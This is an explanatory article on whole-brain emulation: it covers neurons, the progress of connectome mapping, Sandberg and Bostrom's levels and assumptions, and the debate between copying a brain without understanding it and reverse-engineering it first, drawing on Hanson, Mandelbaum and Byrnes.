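# Whole-brain emulation: objections to building a mind by reverse-engineering the brain, and the alternatives

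## What whole-brain emulation is, and two ways of attempting it

Whole-brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is the proposal to scan a particular brain in great detail and use the scan to build a computer model that behaves as the original would. The standard technical statement is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford and examined the requirements for scanning, image processing and computing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) covered the same topics and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal. Some of them want a test bed for neuroscience and medicine. Others hope for AI systems built like human brains, which might be easier to align with human values. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention the economic effects of brains that anyone could copy.

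### Neurons, spikes and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals, mostly on branching fibres called dendrites, and sends signals out along a longer fibre, the axon. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane. If the voltage rises above a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels down the axon. A neuron's spikes are all much alike, so most of the information is in their timing and frequency.

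A synapse is the junction between an axon and the next cell. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, that makes the receiving cell either more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use, which is how neuroscientists think brains do much of their learning. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. It does not show the slower, more diffuse chemical signals that brains also use, such as dopamine and hormones.

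Anyone who wants to run a brain on a computer needs equations to stand in for the cells. The integrate-and-fire neuron is about the simplest model that still produces spikes. It has no shape and no chemistry, only a voltage *V* that input current raises and that leaks back towards a resting value:

τ · d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*rest) + *R* · *I*(*t*)

Here *I* is the input current, *R* is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how fast the leak is. When *V* reaches a threshold, the model emits a spike and resets *V*. More elaborate models simulate the separate ion channels in the membrane or divide the cell into compartments. Researchers still disagree about how much of that detail an emulation needs.

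### Recording, mapping and modelling

The first step of an emulation is to record what an animal's neurons do while it is alive, using either electrodes or calcium imaging. Electrodes detect individual spikes but reach at most a few thousand cells. In calcium imaging, neurons carry a protein that glows when they are active. This method has recorded about a million neurons at once in mouse cortex, but it usually samples between one and thirty times a second, too slowly to separate spikes in many kinds of neuron. Experimenters can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light (optogenetics) and watch what changes elsewhere to identify causes, since passive recording gives only correlations. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time. The highest figures are roughly 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half the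 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*.

Mapping is done after death and destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, and people have to find and correct these errors. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The images also show little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has, and these affect how strongly it responds.

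The two steps can use the same tissue. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes how scientists at Baylor College of Medicine recorded from a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched films and YouTube clips. The Allen Institute then cut that tissue into more than 25,000 layers and imaged them, and a Princeton team reconstructed the cells and their connections.

In the third step, modellers give every mapped neuron an equation, connect the equations according to the map, and adjust the free parameters until the model's activity resembles the recordings. They can test the result on recordings they held back from the fitting, or connect the model to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Even a simple model neuron has hundreds of parameters, and researchers lack enough data to set them. Hardware has not been the obstacle to emulating the worm.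 Schons points out that a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the worm has only about 300 neurons.

### Simulation, emulation and degrees of success

People use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, but the arguments over brain copying depend on keeping them apart. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Take a system S with a state *x* that changes step by step under some rule *f*, given inputs *I*, and that produces outputs *O* through a second rule *g*:

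*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system T has its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*. T simulates S if, with the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, its outputs stay within some tolerance of S's outputs. T emulates S if, in addition, *F* = *f* up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. The relabelling is there because a voltage across a membrane may become a number in computer memory, and that is harmless so long as each state of the brain has its own counterpart and the counterparts follow one another in the same order. (The inequality that Sandberg and Bostrom print bounds the gap between the two states, although their wording is about outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues also define simulation by outputs.)

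An emulator for an old games console shows the difference between emulation and simulation. The program holds a copy of what the console's memory would contain and applies the same instructions that the console's processor would have carried out. It does not model the electronics underneath. It should run even a game that its programmer has never seen, bugs included. If another programmer watched someone play the game for an afternoon and wrote a lookalike, that would be a simulation. The lookalike may be perfect on every level the programmer watched, but it will go wrong at the first hidden room.

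Zanichelli and colleagues make the same point with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent a memory of it, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

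Applied strictly, the formula would rule out emulating a brain. A copy of a chaotic system diverges from the original if its starting state is even slightly off, and a circuit of just three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Real brains work despite that noise, so such a model would be practically indistinguishable from one way the original brain might have behaved.

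They also break "success" into levels, because a project could reach some and miss others.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all the objects at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of the whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has its entry |
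| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a broad range of basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or waking |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to the original brain's than to any other's, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job |
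| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1 and 2 are stores of data rather than running emulations. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set level 6 aside because they consider it poorly understood. Popular accounts of uploading tend to skip the earlier levels and describe 6c. But Schons thinks the first emulations will probably be generic (level 4), with no individual's memories, because researchers will have to pool data from many animals to get enough.

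### How far the mapping has come

Complete wiring maps exist for a few small animals. The first, of *C. elegans*, dates from 1986, and about ten datasets now cover that worm. *Platynereis dumerilii larval connectome* (Peixoto, 2025) catalogues a map of the whole body of a three-day-old marine worm larva. In October 2024, FlyWire, a project in which scientists and volunteers correct neuron tracings made by software, published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons.

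In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus, Google and their partners published a finished map of the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons and some 125 million synaptic connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the team cut a nervous system the size of a poppy seed into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year to image them.

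Work on mapping a vertebrate brain, the zebrafish's, is close behind. Petkova, Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection*, imaged the brain and upper spinal cord of a week-old zebrafish, which together contain more than 180,000 cell bodies. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* project has a draft map of about 140,000 neurons in another young zebrafish, and recordings of the same animal's brain activity during behaviour. Proofreading the map will take around 35 person-years and is not finished. The project may matter more for emulation than the bigger fly map because it combines wiring and activity from one individual.

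Researchers have mapped only samples of mammalian brains. The mouse map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and includes roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. Princeton University (2025) wrote that people had checked "a major portion" of the map, but Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that people had checked a small fraction of the neurons. The next projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres.

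The human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a human brain. Surgeons removed it from a patient's temporal cortex to reach the source of epileptic seizures. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024) counted about 57,000 cells of all types in it. Only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons identified in the sample had been fully proofread by the time of the 2025 review.

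The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain for a billion dollars would require a cost of $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. Recording brain activity is harder because it requires a living brain, which cannot sit under a microscope for years as fixed tissue can. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording of whole mammalian brains to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

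### Copying a brain and reverse-engineering it

There are two quite different ways to turn such data into a working model, and much of the argument about emulation is confused because each side has a different one in mind.

One way to attempt emulation is to copy the brain without understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that this requires a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but little understanding of what the whole is doing. Similarly, someone who writes a console emulator knows the processor thoroughly but may know nothing about the games. Brains are harder to emulate, though, because engineers designed the processor and could document it, while no comparable documentation exists for neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding",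 if only to decide which data to collect and to test whether the model works.

The other way is to reverse-engineer the brain, which means finding out what each part does and why, and then rebuilding its function. Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, gives the example of certain neurons in the mouse's auditory cortex that have receptors for the hormone oxytocin. Byrnes will spend a day puzzling over what these receptors are for. Someone trying to copy the brain would want to know that the receptors are there and how they alter the cell's response, but could ignore their purpose. Byrnes tentatively associates the view that copying is enough with the AI researcher Davidad and the economist Robin Hanson, and expects uploads, if they come at all, to come from reverse-engineering.

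The term "reverse-engineering" is sometimes used for work that belongs to the copying route. Zanichelli and colleagues, for example, write of reverse-engineering the input-output relationships of single neurons, which means measuring the brain's components. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue that even reverse engineering in the strict sense is not a single method, because taking apart an engineered substance and taking apart a computer involve different and incompatible procedures.

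Most objections to emulation apply more strongly to one route than to the other. The objection that we must understand a brain before we can copy it applies only to copying, and someone who holds it may be quite hopeful about reverse-engineering. The objection that taking a brain apart will never explain a mind applies mainly to reverse-engineering. Someone who favors copying can accept almost all of it, and Sandberg and Bostrom do allow that we might learn every component and interaction and still not see how they produce intelligence or consciousness. It weakens the case for copying only to the extent that copying relies on theory to identify the relevant data.

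Some safety objections also apply to only one route. One worry about reverse-engineering is that knowledge of the brain's learning algorithm would go into new AI systems before any emulation was running. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that connectomics might do net good where it makes no attempt to extract that algorithm. A broader argument, that people could build AI with good goals without copying a brain, applies to both routes.

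So does the objection that a simulated brain would not be conscious, because it concerns the finished program, not how it was built. This objection applies to levels 6b and 6c, and a model could fail to reach either level and still do the original's job.

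## The case for copying a brain without understanding it

People who want to copy a brain mostly agree with their critics that nobody understands how brains produce thought, but they think this matters less than it seems to. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. An emulation needs only the first kind of knowledge, in the form of a database of parts and local rules. The whole brain's behaviour should then follow without anyone programming it in. For example, some neuroscientists think that rhythmic firing binds separate concepts together. If they are right, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if the modellers have never heard of the theory.

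*Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011), a sceptical essay, illustrates the idea with a swarm of gnats. One gnat's flight looks random, but the swarm moves smoothly and seemingly with purpose. To reproduce the swarm, a programmer might only need to learn how one gnat behaves around others and then simulate thousands of them.

Copying a brain is attractive because it turns a deep scientific puzzle into a very large measuring job. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the aim as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared this to porting old software to a new machine. Programmers can port a program they don't understand, provided they understand the language it was written in. For a brain, the equivalent of the language would be the behaviour of small units such as synapses or cells.

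### What the claim rests on

Sandberg and Bostrom adopt the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who proposes an untested technology should list its assumptions and experiments that could disprove them. The table below lists five of their practical assumptions, and its last column gives what would refute each one. Sandberg and Bostrom state this for computability, and the other four entries are inferred from what the assumptions claim. A sixth assumption, scale separation, holds that details below some scale don't matter, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists.

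| Assumption | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | An ordinary computer could in principle compute what the brain does, or at least everything that affects behaviour | A clear case of a mental ability that no computer could reproduce; repeated, unexplained failure of emulations would be weaker evidence |
| Non-organicism | Knowledge of the parts and their interactions is enough, without total understanding of the brain | Accurate models of every part, correctly connected, that still fail until someone supplies a theory of what the whole is doing |
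| Component tractability | Scientists can understand the smallest parts of the model well enough to simulate them accurately | A type of cell or synapse that stays unpredictable however much data they collect on it |
| Simulation tractability | A computer that people could actually build can run the model | A demonstration that the necessary detail exceeds what any such machine could handle |
| Brain-centredness | Accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some of the body, not all of it | A good brain model that misbehaves until modellers add the rest of the body in detail |

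People who doubt that the brain is computable often point out that it is analogue. Its voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, and a digital computer must round them. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that rounding is harmless once it is finer than the brain's own noise. Storing a signal in *M* bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 · log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels, or 6 decibels per bit. Electrical recordings from brain tissue show fluctuations of around a millivolt against background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio of at most a hundred. Seven bits would cover that ratio, and ordinary software uses 32 or 64.

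Shores uses the point about noise against digital emulation. Research on artificial neural networks found that analogue noise helps them learn, because small errors lead them to try new connection strengths. Shores infers that an emulation may need real analogue noise and not a digital imitation. The brain's noise may also be 1/f noise, in which Shores expects frequent extreme events and fluctuations that influence later ones. But programmers routinely generate 1/f noise on digital computers, and Shores gives no evidence that a network would learn any worse from a good imitation.

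Shores's argument about identity is stronger. Suppose someone copies a slot machine. If the copy pays out on exactly the same pulls as the original, anyone watching one machine can predict the other, but a slot machine is supposed to be unpredictable. If the copy is properly unpredictable, it will pay out on different pulls. An emulated brain with realistic noise would likewise diverge from the scanned person. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this divergence, which is a problem only for people who expect the copy to keep matching the original.

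Shores also doubts that modellers can ignore the whole. Shores adopts Todd Feinberg's view that no layer of the brain's organisation sits above the others. When someone recognises their grandmother, the cells that pick out lines and the cells that respond only to her have to work together. Shores concludes that modellers would have to understand the higher levels before they could program the lower ones. That doesn't follow, because a copy with the same parts and connections will have the same dependencies between them. The argument would work if a neuron's rule changed with the state of the whole brain in ways that nobody could discover by studying the neuron. This is possible, since some chemicals spread widely and change how neurons respond, but it would be a problem with component tractability.

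Critics also question the assumption that a computer could run the model. Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, cited protein folding as a warning. Biologists knew the sequence of units in many proteins and a good deal about how the units interact, yet they could not compute the shape a protein would fold into, and Lee doubted that computers would manage it "within our lifetimes". About a decade later, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of a great many proteins, although it learned from known structures and did not simulate the chemistry. The analogy was also shaky, because finding a protein's lowest-energy shape means searching an astronomical number of candidates, while running an emulation means updating each part at each time step. The computation an emulation needs therefore grows roughly in line with the number of parts and connections, though it could still be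 prohibitive if the parts have to be molecules.

Component tractability looks like the weakest of the five. In 2008 researchers knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and were still finding more. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation will very likely need to include some of the undiscovered ones. They call this a minor problem because new substances should resemble known ones. But they also write that modelling all these interactions is "probably crucial" and "a sizeable challenge".

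The assumption of brain-centredness would be easier to fix if it proved wrong. Some learned control of movement is in the spinal cord, so an emulated brain with a generic cord might spend months of subjective time in rehabilitation, with its simulated body more or less paralysed. But the cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, so scanning it too would add very little work.

### How much understanding Sandberg and Bostrom concede

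Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation needs "some functional understanding". This weakens their case more than it first appears to, because it makes progress depend on how well scientists already understand each part of the brain. They suggest the retina as a promising early target partly because its workings are fairly familiar. They warn that methods will be hard to develop on systems such as cortical columns and the hippocampus, which thought and memory depend on but whose inputs, outputs and function are poorly characterised. More funding would not easily fix this, since they expect extra money to buy scanning and computing much more readily than understanding.

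A weaker form of the claim still holds. Modellers who don't know whether a property matters can record it anyway, then run the model with and without it to see whether anything changes. This lets them substitute work for theory, but only for properties their instruments can detect. Some tests also need no theory, and passing them would be impressive even if nobody understood how the emulation worked. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom propose training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation has kept the trained responses.

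A failed emulation would be much harder to learn from. An enormous number of parameters might be wrong, and to find the faulty ones modellers would want some idea of what each circuit ought to be doing. Byrnes's counterexamples illustrate this difficulty. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves expect a successful project to involve a broad understanding of many low-level processes, though far less than a full account of the mind. "Copying without understanding" is therefore a slightly misleading name for their position, since they would understand the brain's parts well and the whole as far as testing turned out to require.

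A copy of a brain would also include its faults. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, call Sandberg and Bostrom's assumptions "strong" but accept them for the sake of argument. They conclude that a faithful emulation of a healthy brain would inherit the human capacity for mental disorder. Someone who didn't understand the brain would have no obvious way to leave that capacity out.

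### Hanson's argument from signal processing

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain's parts follow rules simple enough to model. Robin Hanson's argument for this assumption came out of a dispute with Lee. Lee expected any model of a brain to omit something important, since there is no engineer's specification to show which details matter. Lee also expected small errors to grow, as they do in weather forecasts.

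Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He starts by defining a signal processor as a system whose job is to maintain some intended relation between inputs and outputs. A hearing aid is one example. Every such system has far more degrees of freedom (independent physical quantities that can vary) than its job involves. The parts of a hearing aid have temperatures, stray magnetic fields and trillions of jostling atoms, and the wearer doesn't want any of them to affect the sound. The design has to shield the few quantities that carry the signal from all the others, which Hanson calls decoupling.

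Hanson then treats evolution as a designer. Over millions of years it has selected brains for turning particular inputs into useful outputs, so brains should have this separation too. Modellers then need only identify the quantities that carry signals, measure how each part maps incoming signals to outgoing ones, and reproduce those mappings accurately enough. Weather is a poor comparison because it has no function. Hanson admits that nobody knows how many relevant quantities a brain has, and that emulation gets harder the more there are.

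Econlib (2012) published a reply calling Hanson's theories of minds as signal processors "eccentric tautologies". The complaint would be fair if "signal processor" meant anything with inputs and outputs, such as a thunderstorm, but Hanson defines it more narrowly. His argument needs the narrower definition because we should expect decoupling only in a system under pressure to keep its outputs right.

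The physicist Richard Jones disputes the step about evolution. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, on the blog Soft Machines, he explains that engineers give the circuit elements in a phone's processor sharp thresholds, so differences between individual atoms don't affect the ones and zeros. He sees no reason to expect such a clean division in a brain, where processing information continually alters the physical structure. Hanson answers in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, also on Overcoming Bias, that evolution uses modular designs all the time, as organs and specialised cells show, and that engineers already make chips with reconfigurable circuits.

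A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias gives a better counterexample than Jones does. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on reconfigurable chips, and the results depended on stray electrical effects that no engineer would have used. So selection alone doesn't guarantee decoupling. But Thompson's best-known circuit evolved on a single chip, so nothing penalised it for relying on that chip's quirks. Genes have to build brains that work in many different bodies, despite fevers and bad diets. That ought to favour designs that tolerate physical variation, although such a design could still be very hard for an outsider to understand.

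Hanson's favourite evidence is the artificial ear, which some 200,000 people were using at the time. It reproduces the ear's function well enough without simulating the ear's physics. Lee objects that engineers had known for over a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and that they used this knowledge to build the device rather than scanning an ear and copying it. Lee adds that finding the brain's key signal dimensions is the same as understanding how the brain works. Lee is right about the ears. They show that an organ can have few relevant dimensions, but not that anyone could find them without knowing what the organ is for. On the larger point, Hanson answers that modellers need only a decent model of each cell type as a signal processor. This is consistent with the 1994 essay, in which only the brain's larger organisation could remain unknown.

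### Drugs, blows to the head and how good a copy must be

Hanson also points out that people keep functioning after a blow to the head or on drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. On moderate doses of these drugs, they can still do most of what most jobs require. He takes this as a sign that the brain's function is insulated from most of its physical details.

The brain's ability to withstand blows and drugs is only weak evidence that a model can leave out chemical details. A blow or a drug disturbs a complete brain, usually for a limited time, while the brain's regulating machinery is still there to compensate. A model that omits a chemical signal lacks it everywhere and permanently. A small amount of the right drug can also put someone to sleep or make them hallucinate, so behaviour depends closely on at least some chemical quantities. The New Atlantis raised a further problem in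 a critique of reports that IBM had simulated a cat's brain. Even if the brain is so redundant that many low-level details don't matter, modellers still need to find out which ones they can leave out.

Sandberg and Bostrom have better evidence for a narrower conclusion, that a scan of dead tissue can probably do without the brain's ongoing electrical activity, with some amnesia for the period just before the scan. Some people have recovered after nearly drowning in cold water, even though their brain activity had temporarily stopped.

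Hanson can rely on weaker evidence because he claims only that emulations could replace human workers in most of the economy. For that purpose, he thinks the equivalent of human brains on mild drugs would be "plenty sufficient". On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, this is social role-fit emulation. Success at that level wouldn't show that the copy was the same person, or even that it closely resembled one particular person.

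Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is about the society that brain emulation might produce. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that "em" is short for brain emulation. In a talk on the book, he still compared emulation to porting software.

Hanson had already worked out some of the economics in his 1994 essay. If an uploaded contract lawyer agreed to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to make life worth living, copies would multiply until the pay for contract lawyers fell to about the lowest wage that any such upload would accept. A reviewer of the book in Econlib (2016) doubted the technology and found that the reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous". Neither the forecast nor the review settles whether copying would work. The forecast also depends on uploads arriving first, which Hanson thought might happen if human-level software proved hard enough to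 write. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation.

### Mandelbaum's appraisal

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum is sceptical of the copying route but grants several of its premises. In *Everything and More* (2022), Mandelbaum accepts that every mental event is a physical event and that a computer could in principle compute what neurons do. The objection that thinking requires a body doesn't worry Mandelbaum much, because programmers can give the emulation a simulated body and objects to interact with, which is far easier than copying a brain. Mandelbaum also finds it reasonable to define a belief by its causal role, so a silicon system could have beliefs if something in it played that role.

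Mandelbaum denies that a connectome would be enough. In the worm *C. elegans*, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse. Across nervous systems, they can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit, and the wiring diagram shows none of this. Mandelbaum also cites Morgan and Lichtman, two neuroscientists who support connectomics but acknowledge that drugs can bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome. Hanson had used drugs to argue that the brain's chemistry matters less than one might think, but Mandelbaum thinks they show that a copy of the wiring could be "a sickly sloth" when the original was bursting with energy.

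An upload may not want anything if the copied wiring leaves out feelings, because desire seems to involve feeling a certain way. Part of the appeal of uploads is that they come with a person's own goals, so nobody has to design goals for them, but an upload without desires would do nothing on its own. It might not even have beliefs, because on many philosophical theories a state only counts as a belief if it combines with desires to produce action. Mandelbaum describes such uploads as "giant calculators that we neither knew how to control nor understood". This possibility is awkward for anyone copying a brain without understanding it, because they were counting on being able to reason with the upload as they would with a person, and they have no theory of its workings to fall back on.

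A supporter can reply that the copy should include whatever matters below the level of the neuron. (More detail won't help if only living tissue can be conscious.) Mandelbaum thinks this reply gives up the main advantage of copying, because the lower the level, the more people will need to know and upload. But knowing more facts about a brain is different from understanding how it thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that lower-level models generally require less understanding, since the physics of molecules is better known than the functions of brain areas. On that view, Mandelbaum's evidence shows that copying would take more scanning and computing, possibly too much to be feasible, but not that it would require a theory of the mind.

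The bare connectome is also easier to criticize than what the advocates proposed. Sandberg and Bostrom's more detailed models include ion channels and neurotransmitter concentrations. Hanson warned in 1994 that models that got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. Mandelbaum also overstates Sandberg's confidence, reporting it as 50% that emulation will arrive by 2064. The abstract of Sandberg (2014), *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, gives a significant chance of arrival before that date assuming emulation is feasible, which is the point in dispute.

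Mandelbaum's case is a stronger objection to the practical plan. Electron microscope images show little of a cell's chemistry, and Sandberg and Bostrom say it is unclear how much about synaptic strength or neuromodulators can be inferred from shape alone. They suggest testing this by imaging a piece of nervous system whose function scientists already know and trying to work out that function from the images.

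## The case for understanding the brain's algorithms before copying it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, doubts that adding chemical measurements to a wiring diagram would be enough to emulate a brain. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he argues that people who don't know what a circuit is for won't know what to measure in it, or what to fix when their model of it fails. He would prefer to be wrong, since an upload that nobody understood would be hard to modify into something dangerous.

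Copying a brain would produce a program that is essentially a huge list, in which neuron 782384364 has certain properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through a certain type of synapse. Reverse-engineering would produce something more like unusually complicated machine-learning software, with readable learning algorithms and variables with names like "value function". The software would then load enormous tables of numbers from a scan of one person's brain, which would hold that person's memories, beliefs and desires. Nobody would need to interpret these tables. Byrnes therefore wants to understand how brains learn, which is a much smaller task than understanding everything a particular brain has learned.

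Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who coined the term "whole brain emulation", now holds a similar view. He used to emphasise that modellers who knew the basic mechanisms and scanned enough tissue would end up with a working brain. On the podcast *Brain Inspired*, he called this "a bit naïve", because it presumes that they collected the right data and chose the right kind of model, which they can only find out by testing. If they model the hippocampus of a man called Steve, they have to know how human hippocampi work before they can tell whether the model works as one, let alone whether it is Steve's. Koene still thinks they don't need to understand everything about Steve.

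### Parts that don't behave like textbook neurons

Byrnes's most detailed example is how the brain controls the release of milk. While a mother suckles her young, certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. According to the physiologist Gareth Leng, several groups spent decades working out how these cells keep in step, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. Leng's 2008 computer model finally reproduced the bursts. In it, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, usually thought of as the receiving end of a neuron, and these chemicals reach other cells by spreading through the surrounding tissue, which even a perfect connectome would not have shown.

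Someone reverse-engineering the brain could skip nearly all of that work by writing a rule that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling. The researchers who tried to reproduce the pulses with a model of single cells needed decades, even though these neurons are unusually easy to reach and they knew what the model was supposed to do.

The researchers did find release from dendrites, and supporters of copying can fairly say that it is now on the list of things to include. But the researchers looked for it because they had a pulse to explain, and modellers have no such clue in most of the brain. Even if an upload has no use for a milk reflex, people can safely leave these cells out only if they know what the cells are for.

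The second example is about timing. Animals learn to avoid a food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it but, according to Byrnes, not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely reason in the insular cortex, a region that deals with taste. Two molecular changes begin in the neurons there 15 to 30 minutes after an animal tastes something new. One wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight, so the neurons are presumably still primed if a nausea signal arrives during that time.

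This could easily mislead anyone measuring neurons one at a time. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formula, a system's next state depends on its present state and its input. If modellers record voltages but leave out the molecular trace, the same recorded state and input will lead to different results at different times, and the modellers may well attribute the difference to noise. Byrnes admits that an upload could live without taste aversion, but suspects that a similar mechanism makes it easier to use an idea you had three hours ago than one you last thought about yesterday. An upload meant to do research would need that mechanism.

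Other examples show how varied the brain's parts are. Some synapses in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, connect three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its signal out through a dendrite. In the brain's internal clock, astrocytes, which are not neurons, have genes that switch on and off over the day, and this cycle affects when an animal is active.

Receptors may be the worst problem of this kind. Ionotropic receptors change the flow of charged particles into the cell when a chemical binds to them, which is easy to model. Metabotropic receptors instead start a chain of reactions inside the cell. The chain may change how the cell's synapses learn, which genes are active or how much of another chemical the cell makes, and it can do so over almost any length of time. A modeller working from the bottom up would presumably have to trace these chains by experiment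 in every type of neuron that has these receptors.

Neurons can also store information in the cell nucleus, through lasting changes in gene expression (which genes are active). A few researchers, including Randy Gallistel and David Glanzman, think this is central to memory. Byrnes instead holds the usual view that people learn mainly through changes at synapses. But a copy of the brain would still need to include the changes in the nucleus if they matter enough to alter behaviour, and Byrnes doesn't know whether anyone could measure them in slices of a human brain.

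### Whether copying saves any work

Byrnes draws two general arguments from these cases. The first compares how much copying and reverse-engineering each require us to learn. Let *N* be the number of kinds of low-level part, such as types of neuron, that a copier has to characterise, and let *M* be the number of functional circuits that a reverse-engineer has to explain. Copying looks attractive if the brain's many circuits are built from a few kinds of part, so that *N* is far smaller than *M*. Byrnes suggests that *N* is roughly equal to *M* because the parts are so varied.

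Byrnes also argues for an upper limit on *M*. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and these have to specify the brain's algorithms and build the rest of the body, so the number of separate functional pieces is probably in the hundreds or low thousands.

The ceiling supports the argument less than it seems to, because the same 20,000 genes also build every type of cell. If a small genome limits *M*, it ought to limit *N* as well. The evidence that *N* is large is also rather weak. Byrnes infers it from one unusual synapse and a suspicion that there are many more, although the 200-odd neuromodulators that Sandberg and Bostrom counted also suggest it. Even if *M* and *N* were equal, one approach might take more work than the other. A laboratory can automate the measurement of cell types, but somebody has to have an idea before they can say what a circuit is for. On the other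 hand, the reverse-engineer can ignore every property of a cell that doesn't affect its job. So the argument removes a reason to expect copying to be easier, but it doesn't show that copying is harder.

### Repairing a model that doesn't work

Byrnes's second argument is stronger. If a simulation doesn't reproduce the behaviour of the brain it came from, its makers have a bad model and, without a theory of what the parts do, "no clue how to fix it". Suppose they left out gene expression. If they understood its role in the circuit, they could work out how the omission would affect the simulation and perhaps find a simpler substitute. If they didn't, they couldn't tell whether the omission had caused the failure. Even if the model seemed to work, they couldn't be sure it was accurate enough.

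Byrnes supports this with a passage from *The Idea of the Brain*, a book by the science historian Matthew Cobb, but warns that the details need checking. Lobsters and crabs have a cluster of thirty-odd neurons that produces rhythms for the stomach. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for decades and have extensively recorded and modelled its cells, but they still can't fully explain how the rhythms arise. One difficulty is that the same neuron can behave very differently in different animals. Cobb also describes two rival models of motion detection, one based on a weevil and the other on a rabbit. A fruit-fly connectome of the relevant circuit, published in 2017, didn't settle which model was right, even though it showed which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory.

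In both cases, researchers knew what the circuit did and could keep adjusting their models until they matched it. Byrnes expects the job to be much harder where nobody knows what a circuit is supposed to do. Byrnes also lists the worm *C. elegans*, because nobody had managed to build a fully lifelike model of its 302 neurons, but admits to knowing little about the details.

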